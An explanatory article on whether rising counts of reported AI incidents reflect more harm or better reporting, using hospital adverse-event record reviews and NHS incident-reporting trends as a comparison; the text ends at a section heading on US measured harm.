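# Rising counts of reported AI incidents: more harm or better reporting?

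## What an incident count measures

AI incident databases publicly collect cases where an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, a robotaxi driving onto light-rail tracks, or a fraud using a cloned voice. Few laws require anyone to report such cases, so researchers, journalists and officials rely on these databases as the closest thing they have to a record of AI's harms. The counts have risen steeply, and people disagree about why. AI may be causing more harm per use, many more people may be using it, or a larger share of the harm may be getting recorded.

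Most published figures come from two collections. Editors and contributors have built the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2020, mainly from news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically extracts cases from news in many languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly count had stayed under 100 until 2022. AIM collects more broadly, and its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

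Both collections have kept growing. The AI Incident Database's (AIID) editors number incidents in the order they enter them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), the editor's quarterly summary, listed numbers 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025. By mid-November 2026, little more than a year later, the database's front page showed Incident 1828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from 16,133 at the end of June. The AIM totals are not comparable with the monthly peak of 435 because they include "hazards", the OECD's word for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reported that hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries in spring 2026. A hazard can be just a warning, such as an entry for 2 December 2026 that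 consists of Elon Musk's remarks in interviews about human extinction.

Editors add old cases as they find them, so a year's total can keep rising long after the year ends. Both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn readers of this. The 148 incident numbers that Atherton (2026) listed in *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 include those for a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and a failed earthquake alert in Turkey from February 2023. The time between an event and its entry in a database is the *reporting delay*. A comparison of two years is fair only if both have had the same amount of time for late entries to be added. The figure for 2025 is also unsettled. TechRound (2026) reported that the news outlet Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the same database, compared with the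 AI Index's 362. Late additions or a different way of counting could explain the difference. Growth over 2024 would be 48% using Cybernews's count, compared with 55% using the AI Index figures.

### The terms

An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred and an AI system, or medical care, played a part. A *report* is one account of an incident, such as a news article or a form that a nurse fills in, and one incident can have dozens of reports. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AIID's stated scope includes "harms or near harms", so it counts near misses as incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm. A near miss would therefore add to the AIID's headline figure but not to AIM's count of incidents.

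*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as hospital admissions, miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The *capture probability* is the chance that a harmful event appears in a given count. It depends on the count as much as on the event, since the same crash may be almost certain to appear in a regulator's files and unlikely to appear in a collection of news stories.

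### Three factors behind one number

These quantities fit together in a simple identity:

**expected count = exposure × harm rate × capture probability**

Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 does harm, and a database records 2% of the harmful ones. That makes 100 harmful conversations and, on average, two entries. If the database also accepts near misses, the harm rate has to include them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix together the same three factors: the scale of use, the frequency of harm per use and the tendency to report.

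The word "expected" allows for chance, which will put a real count somewhat above or below the product. But chance is a poor explanation for the AIID's rise from 233 to 362. If incidents arrive independently of one another, the usual margin of error puts the underlying growth between about 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold. So some factor changed between the two years, and the dispute is over which one.

Because the three factors multiply, so do their growth factors. The AIID count grew by a factor of 362 ÷ 233, or 1.55, and therefore

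**1.55 = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in capture probability**

This is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three of its solutions, with made-up values for exposure and capture:

| Exposure | Capture probability | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| doubled | unchanged | fell by 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78) |
| doubled | halved | rose by 55% (1.55 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1.55) |
| unchanged | rose from 2% to 3.1% | unchanged |

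In the top row, AI became a good deal safer per use. In the middle row, it became a good deal more dangerous, and the database missed much of the deterioration. In the bottom row, harm did not change by any measure. All three rows reproduce the AIID figures of 233 and 362 exactly, so choosing between them requires outside information.

The total number of harmful events is exposure multiplied by harm rate. To learn whether that total grew, an analyst needs only the factor by which capture probability changed, and can divide the growth in the incident count, 1.55, by that factor. To learn whether each use became more harmful, the analyst also needs the change in exposure. Estimates of AI use exist, though their quality is uneven. Estimates of capture probability are much scarcer, and both questions depend on them.

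Modest changes could raise the share of harmful events captured from 2% to 3.1%, which would still leave almost 97% outside the database. Before an event becomes an entry, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record on. The people running the database then have to find the record and judge it to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe this process as a funnel of six filters. If an event's chance of passing each filter rose by just under 8%, its overall chance of being captured would rise by 55%, because the six improvements compound.

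Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of those harmed. Because Atherton works with the reports directly, this is good evidence that a larger share of incidents is now recorded, but it doesn't show how much larger. In a small example from Atherton's own work, a deliberate search of local news from Kosovo added at least 15 cases from that country to the batch for May to July 2026. Medical statisticians call this problem *surveillance bias*, the appearance of more harm where people look harder for it.

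The identity is also a simplification, because a database has no single capture probability. Dramatic, public harms are far more likely to reach the news than slow, private ones. Suppose there are 1,000 conspicuous events, of which a database captures 10%, and 100,000 obscure events, of which it captures 0.1%. Each kind yields 100 entries, for a total of 200. If conspicuous events double and both capture rates stay the same, the count rises by half, to 300, although the total number of harmful events rises by only 1%. If obscure events double instead, the count also rises to 300, but the total number of harmful events nearly doubles.

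The mix of recorded AI incidents has shifted considerably. Booth describes an analysis in which a language model sorted AIID cases by type. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The total can rise because one easily noticed kind of harm has spread, and it is then a poor guide to trends in the other kinds.

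The OECD also divides the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. In a talk at the AAAI research conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described the number of incidents as rising but their share of all AI-related news events as stable. The monitor's website describes the share as having fallen. This is evidence against the idea that AI news has simply become more negative, but it does not give a rate of harm. News coverage grows with product launches, investment rounds and election speeches about AI, whether or not people use AI more. If AI coverage doubled while harmful events and reports of them each grew by half, the share would fall by a quarter even though harm had increased.

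### What "rising harm" can mean

Even if the capture probability were known, the claim that AI harm is rising would be ambiguous, because people use it to mean at least three different things.

A rising count may reflect more harm in total, with more people defrauded, injured or wrongly arrested this year than last. This matters most to the police forces and health services that deal with the victims. It may also reflect more harm per use, which would show that the systems, or the ways people use them, have become more dangerous. Total harm and harm per use can move in opposite directions, and in one case they seem to have done so. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots in search of support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. All such conversations rose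 from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those that went wrong rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad conversations thus grew by two thirds, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. These numbers are rough because they extend OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues put only medium confidence in the result. But the same pattern appears whenever use grows faster than safety improves.

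The third meaning is more severe harm. A plain count doesn't measure the *severity mix*, the shares of recorded incidents that involve no harm, minor harm, serious harm and death. Two consecutive AIID entries from November 2026 differ widely in severity. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that struck a stone wall and hurt nobody. Each adds one to the total, so a year with fewer incidents could easily be much worse.

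Weighting incidents by severity is the obvious remedy, but it requires people to agree on the weights. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the files on ten AIID incidents and rated the severity of each across ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally labeled "fair", on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test was small, and the files were often incomplete. Still, a reported trend in severity based on such ratings could result from the raters' judgments as easily as from changes in the incidents.

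The mix of severities in a database also depends on which incidents get reported. If serious cases almost always reach the news and minor ones seldom do, serious cases will be overrepresented at first. As reporting improves, the database will add more minor cases and the average severity will fall, even if the number of deaths stays the same. A falling share of fatal incidents is therefore consistent with better reporting, safer systems, or both.

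More harm and better reporting can both raise an incident count at the same time, and their effects multiply. If total harm rose by 25% and capture probability rose by 24%, the count would rise by 55%. More harm can also lead to better reporting, because a suicide or a large fraud sends reporters looking for similar cases, and they find some that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Evidence that one factor grew doesn't show that the other stayed constant, so explaining a rise in the count requires estimating how much each contributed.

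### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

Hospitals have the same difficulty. When staff file more reports of things going wrong, managers have to decide whether care is getting worse or staff are becoming more candid. But hospitals also have a second measurement of the same harm that doesn't depend on anyone reporting it, which AI mostly lacks. In a *record review*, trained reviewers read a sample of patient records and look for *adverse events*, meaning harm caused by medical care and not by the patient's underlying illness. Hospitals also know how many patients they admit, so they can count exposure directly.

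The two measurements together make it possible to estimate the unknowns in the identity. If reviewers find 50 adverse events in a sample of records, and staff had reported five of them, the capture probability is about 10%. Suppose the number of reports doubles over the next few years while admissions stay level. If the reviewers' findings also stay level, reporting has improved and care has not deteriorated. If the findings double too, patients are coming to more harm. Record reviews also contain errors, since reviewers disagree and records leave things out, but the reviews can still be used to check the report counts because those errors are largely separate from a nurse's decision to fill in a form.

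## Reviews of patient records compared with hospital incident reports

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has twice reviewed the records of hospital patients to measure how much harm their care had done. The patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Each time, OIG then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events they had on file. The share of patients harmed hardly changed, from 27% of those discharged in October 2008 to 25% of those discharged in October 2018. But the share of harmful events that OIG could confirm in the hospitals' files rose from 14% to about 35%.

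### How reviewers find harm

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes how the 2018 review selected patients. OIG drew 800 at random from the 1,076,344 Medicare patients discharged from short-stay hospitals in the month studied. It dropped 30 because the hospital was under an unrelated investigation or could not supply complete records, which left 770 patients with 834 admissions. Because the selection was random, patients whose injuries nobody had remarked on were as likely to be in the sample as those whose injuries had led to an inquiry.

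Registered nurses screened all 834 admissions with a "trigger tool", a list of clues that care may have gone wrong, such as a fall, a very low blood glucose reading or a transfer to intensive care. The nurses flagged 220 admissions for possible harm. A second reader checked the admissions they had not flagged and added another 24. OIG automatically added 149 more because those patients had returned to hospital within 30 days.

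Six physicians then read the complete records of these 393 admissions. They judged whether care or the illness itself had caused any harm, how severe each event was, and whether better care would have prevented it. They found 299 harmful events. OIG reserves the term "adverse event" for the 115 that prolonged a stay, caused permanent damage, required life-saving treatment or contributed to a death. It calls the other 184 "temporary harm", though all 299 are adverse events under the broader definition.

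The total number of events depends on the counting rules. When one harm led to another, as when an infection caused septic shock and then death, the physicians counted a single event. They counted two episodes of low blood sugar as one event only if the episodes occurred within 24 hours of each other. A review that counted each harm separately would find more events in the same patients, so totals from two reviews are comparable only if both used the same rules.

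In the last step, OIG asked hospitals whether an incident reporting system had captured each event. For the patients discharged in October 2008, physicians had found 302 events at 195 hospitals. OIG sent each hospital a request that identified the patient and the stay, described the event and asked for supporting documents, such as the incident form or an infection log, if the event had been captured. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), 189 hospitals replied, covering 293 of the events. For the 2018 patients, OIG used a survey, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports answers for 266 of the 299 events.

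### What reviewers miss

Record review is the best measure of hospital harm in wide use, but it is far from perfect. HHS OIG thinks its reviewers probably missed some events. They could work only from what staff had written down. Also, a physician who knows how a case ended may be too quick to conclude that someone should have prevented the harm.

Reviewers also disagree. Of the 244 admissions that either reader flagged in the 2018 screening, the first nurse had not flagged 24, or about one in ten. The physicians held ten conference calls to settle hard cases and discuss every death. These calls make the final list more consistent, but they don't show how much the physicians would have disagreed if each had worked alone.

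The definition of harm can affect the measured rate more than either problem. Kennerly and colleagues (2014), whose results HHS OIG tabulates, reviewed 9,017 patient encounters at eight hospitals in one US health system. They found harm in 21% of admissions when they counted only harm that occurred during the stay, and in 33% when they also counted harm from earlier care that was present on arrival.

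*Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari et al., 2007) compared reviewers' findings from the notes of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital with staff reports about the same patients. The two sources together yielded 324 incidents, including many that did no harm. Of these, 270 appeared only in the notes, 21 only in staff reports and 33 in both, so the reviewers missed 21 of the 54 incidents that staff reported. But they found all 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed the patient, while staff had reported only six. A near miss often leaves no trace in a patient's notes, so record reviews can reliably check counts of harm, but not counts that include near misses.

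### How much hospitals recorded

Every study of this kind has found that hospitals record only a minority of the harm in incident reports. *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events* (Cullen and colleagues, 1995) covered only harm from medicines in a US hospital. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen and colleagues, 2011) compared the standard Global Trigger Tool with other methods.

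| Study | Sample | Events | Recorded by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | one US hospital | 54 adverse drug events | 3 (6%) |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 admissions, three US hospitals, 2004 | 393 adverse events | 4 (1%) |
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions, one English hospital, 2004 | 324 incidents, with or without harm | 54 (17%) |
| HHS OIG, 2008 patients | 780 patients, US | 293 adverse events | 40 (14%) |
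| HHS OIG, 2018 patients | 770 patients, US | 266 adverse events | 94 (35%) |

The percentages do not show a trend over time because each study defined a record differently. Classen and colleagues counted only voluntary reports by staff. OIG also counted specialised logs, such as those for tracking infections, which contained 11 of the 40 events recorded in 2008. The other 29, or 10% of all harmful events identified, were in general incident reporting systems.

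The share of patient harm events that hospitals missed in 2018 is less certain than the headlines suggest. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the main report on the 2018 patients, compares that share with the 86% missed in 2008. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% in 2018, and that OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Capture rose from 14% to 51% only if hospitals recorded every one of those unclear events.

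In the 2008 study, OIG classed all 293 events as either captured or not, so it would have counted an event as missed if the paperwork had disappeared. That makes 35% more comparable with the earlier 14%, and 51% an upper limit. The true figure for 2018 may well lie between 35% and 51%, because hospitals had more time to lose records. They answered in 2023, about five years after the events, while OIG requested the records for the 2008 events after two years.

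Chance cannot explain the rise. OIG's 95% confidence interval for 2008 is 10% to 18%. A simple calculation for 2018, which treats the events as independent, gives 30% to 41%. Even if hospitals had missed all 33 events for which they gave no answer, they would still have captured 31%.

Hospitals seem to have improved at capturing events largely by searching for them more actively. Fierce Healthcare reports that they most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). In 2008, nurses noticed 24 of the 40 recorded events during ordinary care. This comparison is loose because OIG classified detection slightly differently each time. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes OIG's view that investment in patient safety probably contributed to the progress.

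The change also makes the two measurements less independent. When a hospital finds harm by reading its own records, it relies on the same notes as OIG's reviewers, so both miss harm that nobody wrote down. The 35% is therefore best read as the share of documented harm that hospitals captured, and they probably captured a smaller share of all harm.

### Why staff did not record events

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators to explain each unrecorded event from 2008. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had not considered the event reportable. The most common reasons were that nobody had made a perceptible error (12%), that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), and that the harm was slight or staff had put it right (11%). Another 25% of events were of a kind staff normally reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague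 would file the form. OIG calculates that if staff had reported those events, incident reports would have captured 38% of all events instead of 14%.

These explanations came from administrators about two years later, not from the nurses and doctors involved. But the answers about 2018 are similar. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* breaks down the missed events by reason. Staff did not consider 46% of them to be harm and could not distinguish 20% from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%), and 4% were discovered only after discharge. Hospitals accepted that their systems should have caught 8%.

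Eight per cent of the missed events is about 4% of all events. In 2008, administrators attributed a quarter of all events to lapses of this kind, but the questionnaires differed, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. Some definitions were so narrow that several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

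A hospital could fairly object that OIG's standard is too broad. Physicians judged 43% of the 2018 events preventable, and counting only those would have lowered the share of patients harmed from 25% to 13%. On this view, a known side effect of a correctly prescribed drug is an accepted risk of treatment that a nurse need not report.

HHS OIG cites an argument from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit group, that counting all harm allows better comparisons over time. The types of harm that doctors can prevent change as medicine improves. For example, doctors now regard bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes placed in large veins, as widely preventable. A count limited to preventable harm can therefore rise because medicine has improved, even if no more patients are hurt. This is a good reason to use the broad definition to measure trends, even if the narrow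 one is fairer for judging a hospital's staff.

### Recorded harm can triple while harm stays level

The OIG figures give the harm rate and the capture probability for both years. Nobody compiled a national tally of hospitals' own records, but we can calculate from these figures what one would have shown.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events found by reviewers, per 1,000 patients | 387 | 388 | 1.0 |
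| Share recorded by hospitals | 13.7% | 35.3% (upper limit 51%) | 2.6 (upper limit 3.7) |
| Recorded events per 1,000 patients | 53 | 137 (upper limit 198) | 2.6 (upper limit 3.7) |

The reviewers found almost exactly as many events per patient as before, although recorded events had grown by 10% to 14% a year for a decade. Someone who saw only the recorded events might reasonably have concluded that hospitals were becoming much more dangerous. The number of Medicare patients discharged in the month rose by only 8%, which would have added little to the total.

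A rougher calculation from the headline percentages multiplies 27% by 14% for 2008, and 25% by 35% or 51% for 2018, which gives growth of 2.3 to 3.4 times. This is rougher because 27% and 25% are shares of patients, while the capture figures (14%, 35% and 51%) are shares of events, and some patients suffered several events. The table uses event counts throughout, which avoids this mismatch.

Part of the growth may come from a change in OIG's question. OIG asked about incident reporting systems in the study of 2008 patients, and about "incident reporting or other surveillance systems" in the study of 2018 patients. It had already accepted infection logs and similar documents in the first study, so the difference is smaller than the wording suggests, but its size is unknown. Counting more sources raises the capture probability even if staff file no more reports. The calculation therefore shows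 how far recorded harm can diverge from actual harm, but it is weak evidence that staff became more willing to report.

The flat trend in harm is also an estimate. With samples of this size, the fall from 27% to 25% is compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. HHS OIG left the comparison out of its formal findings for this reason and discussed it separately with its limitations. The uncertainty matters little for the argument about recording, because even a rise of about a tenth would account for only a small part of a 2.6-fold increase.

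Medicare patients were sicker in 2018, and sicker patients are easier to harm. The share with chronic kidney disease, for example, had doubled from 12.3% to 24.5%. OIG had also widened some definitions, for instance to include more cases where staff failed to give needed care. Both changes would tend to raise the 2018 figure, so harm to comparable patients may well have fallen. Other federal agencies reported such a fall for particular infections.

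### Which events go missing

Hospitals failed to record most of the worst cases. In 2008 they recorded 12.9% of the more serious events and 14.2% of the temporary ones, a difference well within chance. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. The unrecorded events included the deaths of four patients from bleeding after they received blood-thinning drugs, according to HHS OIG. Fierce Healthcare reports that severity made no difference among the 2018 patients either, although hospitals were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures.

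As a result, the share of serious events in the 2008 records was close to correct, even though the total was far too low. Serious events made up 40% of what hospitals recorded and 42% of what reviewers found. The same may not be true of counts drawn from the news.

Hospitals recorded some types of event far more often than others. In the 2008 sample, they had recorded all five falls with injury but none of the 24 cases of fluid overload, in which a patient receives more intravenous fluid than the body can handle. They had recorded five of 19 early-stage pressure ulcers, two of 17 episodes of low blood sugar and none of five blood clots in the deep veins or lungs. The numbers are small, and with dozens of categories a few will look extreme by luck. But luck is very unlikely to explain the result for falls. If each event had the average 13.7% chance of being recorded, the chance of recording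 all five would be about 1 in 20,000.

A fall happens at a definite moment, usually has an obvious cause and gets much attention in staff training, while fluid overload develops over hours and can look like the patient's own heart or kidney trouble. Administrators told OIG they worried that underreporting would draw money toward harms that are easy to see and away from slower ones such as blood clots. The 2008 figures support this concern. Falls were 12.5% of the events in the hospitals' incident reports but only 1.7% of the harm, while fluid overload was 8% of the harm and absent from the reports. If fluid overload had doubled the following year, the reports might not have shown it.

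Hospitals reported few of the events they recorded to outside bodies. Federal programmes or state law required them to report 15 of the 94 events captured in 2018, and HHS OIG found that they had reported five. They reported another seven voluntarily. In total, hospitals reported 12 of the 266 harmful events externally, or fewer than one in 20, excluding confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which OIG did not count. The events that hospitals should have reported to a state but did not included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules, and others could not determine whether they had made a report.

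## Hospital reporting trends compared with measured harm

England has kept a national tally of incident reports since 2003. The National Health Service (NHS), which provides most of the country's hospital care, collected them in the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). Staff described an incident on their hospital's software and graded the harm, and the hospital then uploaded the record. Reporting was largely voluntary. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports in 2003–2005 from acute hospitals, which treat emergencies and short-term illness. In 2013 alone, these hospitals filed 1,093,091.

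More harm cannot account for a sixteenfold increase in reports. Hospitals were still joining the reporting system in the early years, and NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2022) notes that all NHS organisations could use it only from 2005. Staff also reported very little of the harm at first. In the English hospital that Sari and colleagues studied, reports of harm could have grown 18-fold with no increase in injuries.

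### Which reports grew

Growth since 2010 is more informative, because by then the whole NHS had access. The table covers all NHS care in England, including mental health and community services. Its first row comes from Clinical Services Journal's *Latest safety incident figures*, and the rest come from NHS England.

| Period | Incidents per month | No harm | Low harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm or death | Moderate harm or worse, per month |
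|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2010 – Mar 2011 | 94,000 | 69% | 24% | 6% | 1% | about 6,600 |
| Apr 2021 – Mar 2022 | 195,000 | 70.6% | 26.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6,700 |
| Jul – Dec 2024 | 250,000 | 64.3% | 29.6% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 14,100 |
| Jan – Mar 2026 | 268,000 | 64.0% | 30.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 14,300 |

Between 2010–11 and 2021–22 the number of reported incidents doubled, but the number graded as moderate harm or worse hardly changed, so nearly all the growth was in incidents that did little or no harm. The figure of 6,600 is calculated from rounded percentages, and the true number could be anywhere from about 5,700 to 7,500. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion.

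The types of incident changed too. Falls and other patient accidents made up 28% of incidents in 2010–11 and 12% in 2021–22. Their number dropped from about 26,000 a month to 24,000, while all other incidents rose from about 68,000 to 171,000. Falls are the events that hospitals are most likely to record, as the OIG reviews found in the United States, so they had the least room to grow through better reporting, and the growth came in categories that hospitals used to miss. Better fall prevention alongside worsening care elsewhere would produce the same figures, and the pandemic had changed which patients were in hospital by 2021. But better reporting explains both the small change in falls and the large rise in other incidents with a single cause.

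Near misses with medicines fit the same explanation. Howell and colleagues found that reports from pharmacies had about three times the odds of describing no harm. Pharmacists check prescriptions against what a patient should be taking, which catches errors before the patient takes the medicine. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacies may instead simply have more near misses.

### What the change of system did

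In July 2021 NHS England began to replace the NRLS with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE). The last NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) switched in July 2024. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026) gives monthly counts for both systems. Together the systems received 2.34 million incidents in 2021, 2.57 million in 2022, 2.79 million in 2023 and 3.02 million in 2024.

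The totals for 2023 and 2024 may count some incidents twice, because most organisations kept sending records to the old system after joining the new one and NHS England cannot link the two sets. The second half of each year gives a cleaner comparison, because the overlap had ended by July 2024. Incidents rose by 10% between the second halves of 2021 and 2022, and then by about 8% a year to the second half of 2024. The new system therefore caused no obvious jump in the total.

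The switch to a new reporting system coincided with a jump in recorded severity. NHS England compared monthly averages under the old system (January 2021 to September 2023) with those under the new one (July to December 2024). No-harm incidents rose by 3%, low harm by 30%, moderate harm by 89% and severe harm by 87%. Fatal incidents rose by 128%, from 558 a month to 1,273.

The figure for no-harm incidents is probably too low, because the new averages leave out about 18,400 incidents a month for which the number of patients was unknown. NHS England's preliminary analysis suggests that these incidents involved no patient. If staff would have graded them "no harm" in the old system, no-harm incidents rose by 16%, and fatal incidents still grew eight times as fast.

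NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased this much, and offers other explanations. Hospitals used to check the harm grade before uploading a record, but the new system takes records live. Staff unfamiliar with the new forms may be coding less accurately. They may also be giving less priority to minor incidents. The mix of organisations submitting records has also changed.

Under-reporting of minor incidents would raise deaths as a share of records but could not add 700 recorded deaths a month. The mix of organisations has changed mostly outside hospitals, in general practices and pharmacies, which submit around 1% of records. The loss of the old check is a more convincing explanation, since it would affect every trust. Staff can still correct a grade later, but the figures were still high when NHS England extracted the data in January 2026, more than a year after the incidents.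 If the missing check is the cause, later corrections are not making up for it.

Trusts switched systems at different times, so comparing them can show whether the software raised the counts. If each trust's recorded fatal incidents doubled in the month it switched, the new software explains the increase. A gradual rise across all trusts could mean that patients were coming to more harm. This comparison is feasible because NHS England has released monthly counts by trust and degree of harm.

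Deadlines and delays also affected the old counts. The NRLS received 276,300 incidents in May 2022 and only 183,903 in June, because organisations sent in large batches before the cut-off for official statistics. Differences between May and June in the old data therefore reflected administrative habits. The median delay between an incident and its arrival in the national system was about 20 days, and is now zero.

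NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) gives 804,069 incidents for January to March 2026, almost the same as the 805,057 in the 2025 edition for the same months a year earlier. Both counts date from early June, so late entries had equal time to arrive. Recorded deaths fell by 14% and severe harm by 10%. Care may have become safer, or staff may have become more careful with the new form. This one comparison is weak evidence that the count has levelled off, because NHS England counted 829,985 incidents for October to December 2025, about 9% more than the transition report gives for a year earlier. That gap is partly because the transition report leaves out records with no clear location.

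### Two readings of one increase

NHS staff reported 8.9% more incidents in the six months to September 2013 than in the same months of 2012. *NHS safety* (2014), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, sets out two interpretations of this rise without choosing between them. In 2014, the Daily Mail ran a headline about a 9% jump within six months in patients "wrongly diagnosed or given incorrect drugs". NHS England said the same figure showed the service "continuing to get better at recognising and reporting patient safety incidents".

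The Mail's headline wrongly treated reported incidents as patients harmed, although most harm nobody, and it described a change over a year as a change over six months. But NHS England had no better evidence for its own interpretation, since the number of reports would have risen just as much if staff had recorded a slightly larger share of the same incidents.

NHS England still says in its quarterly publications that the yearly increase "likely reflects improved recording culture" and is not necessarily a sign of declining safety. The transition report is firmer, stating that the increase "must not" be interpreted as a sign of declining safety. The softer quarterly wording leaves open the possibility that care is getting worse.

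### Hospitals that report more

Some research supports the idea that frequent reporting is a good sign. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) followed every acute hospital in England for 18 months from when it joined the NRLS. Reporting rose steadily. Hospitals with higher rates scored better on safety culture in the NHS staff survey and had better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. Falls also made up a smaller share of their reports, presumably because they were catching more incidents of other kinds. The national figures later moved the same way.

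Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. The National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the NRLS at the time, emphasised the favourable evidence, telling NHS organisations that high and consistent reporting tends to accompany a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009).

Howell and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data. They obtained 5,879,954 reports from 148 acute trusts, covering January 2003 to May 2013, and left out specialist hospitals to keep the trusts comparable. For 2011, they calculated each trust's reports per 100 admissions (the median was 5.87) and correlated these rates with other facts about the trusts. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, −1 means that they are exact opposites, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

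| Compared with reports per 100 admissions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deaths relative to the number expected | −0.01 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff get feedback on changes made | 0.20 |
| Staff say they reported an incident last month | 0.18 |
| Staff say they saw an incident last month | 0.09 |
| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 |

The correlation with mortality is very close to zero, which counts equally against the view that high-reporting hospitals are dangerous and the view that they are safe. With about 150 trusts, though, the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.17 to 0.15. The mortality measure is also crude. It adjusts for patients' age and illnesses, but Howell and colleagues cite a later study in which it was only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care would have prevented.

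In the last three rows of the table, whether staff had *seen* an incident was not significantly related to their trust's reporting rate, but whether they had *reported* one was. We would expect this if reporting rates differ between trusts more because of willingness to report than because of how many things go wrong. But the correlations are all small. The largest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings, so reporting culture, at least as the survey measures it, leaves most of the differences unexplained.

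The paper's findings on lawsuits are unreliable and do not establish that hospitals which report more get sued less. The abstract and conclusion state that hospitals with more reports faced significantly fewer negligence claims, but in the paper's tables this correlation is weak and not significant (−0.15, p = 0.12). The only significant result for claims is that trusts with more claims per bed had more reports of *harm*. The results section wrongly calls this correlation negative, while the discussion section correctly calls it positive.

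Reports of actual harm may contain some information that the total does not. Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer harm reports, although their overall reporting was not significantly different. Trusts that reported more deaths had slightly higher mortality (a correlation of 0.16). Better staffing may have prevented harm, or the busiest wards may differ in other ways. Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to judge a hospital's safety.

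In early 2026, acute trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days, according to NHS England. Patients in one general hospital are unlikely to come to 14 times as much harm as patients in another, so differences in reporting probably explain at least some of the gap.

However, a comparison between hospitals in one year cannot explain a national trend. If care had worsened at the same pace everywhere, the ranking of trusts and every correlation in the table would have stayed the same.

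### Measured harm in the United States

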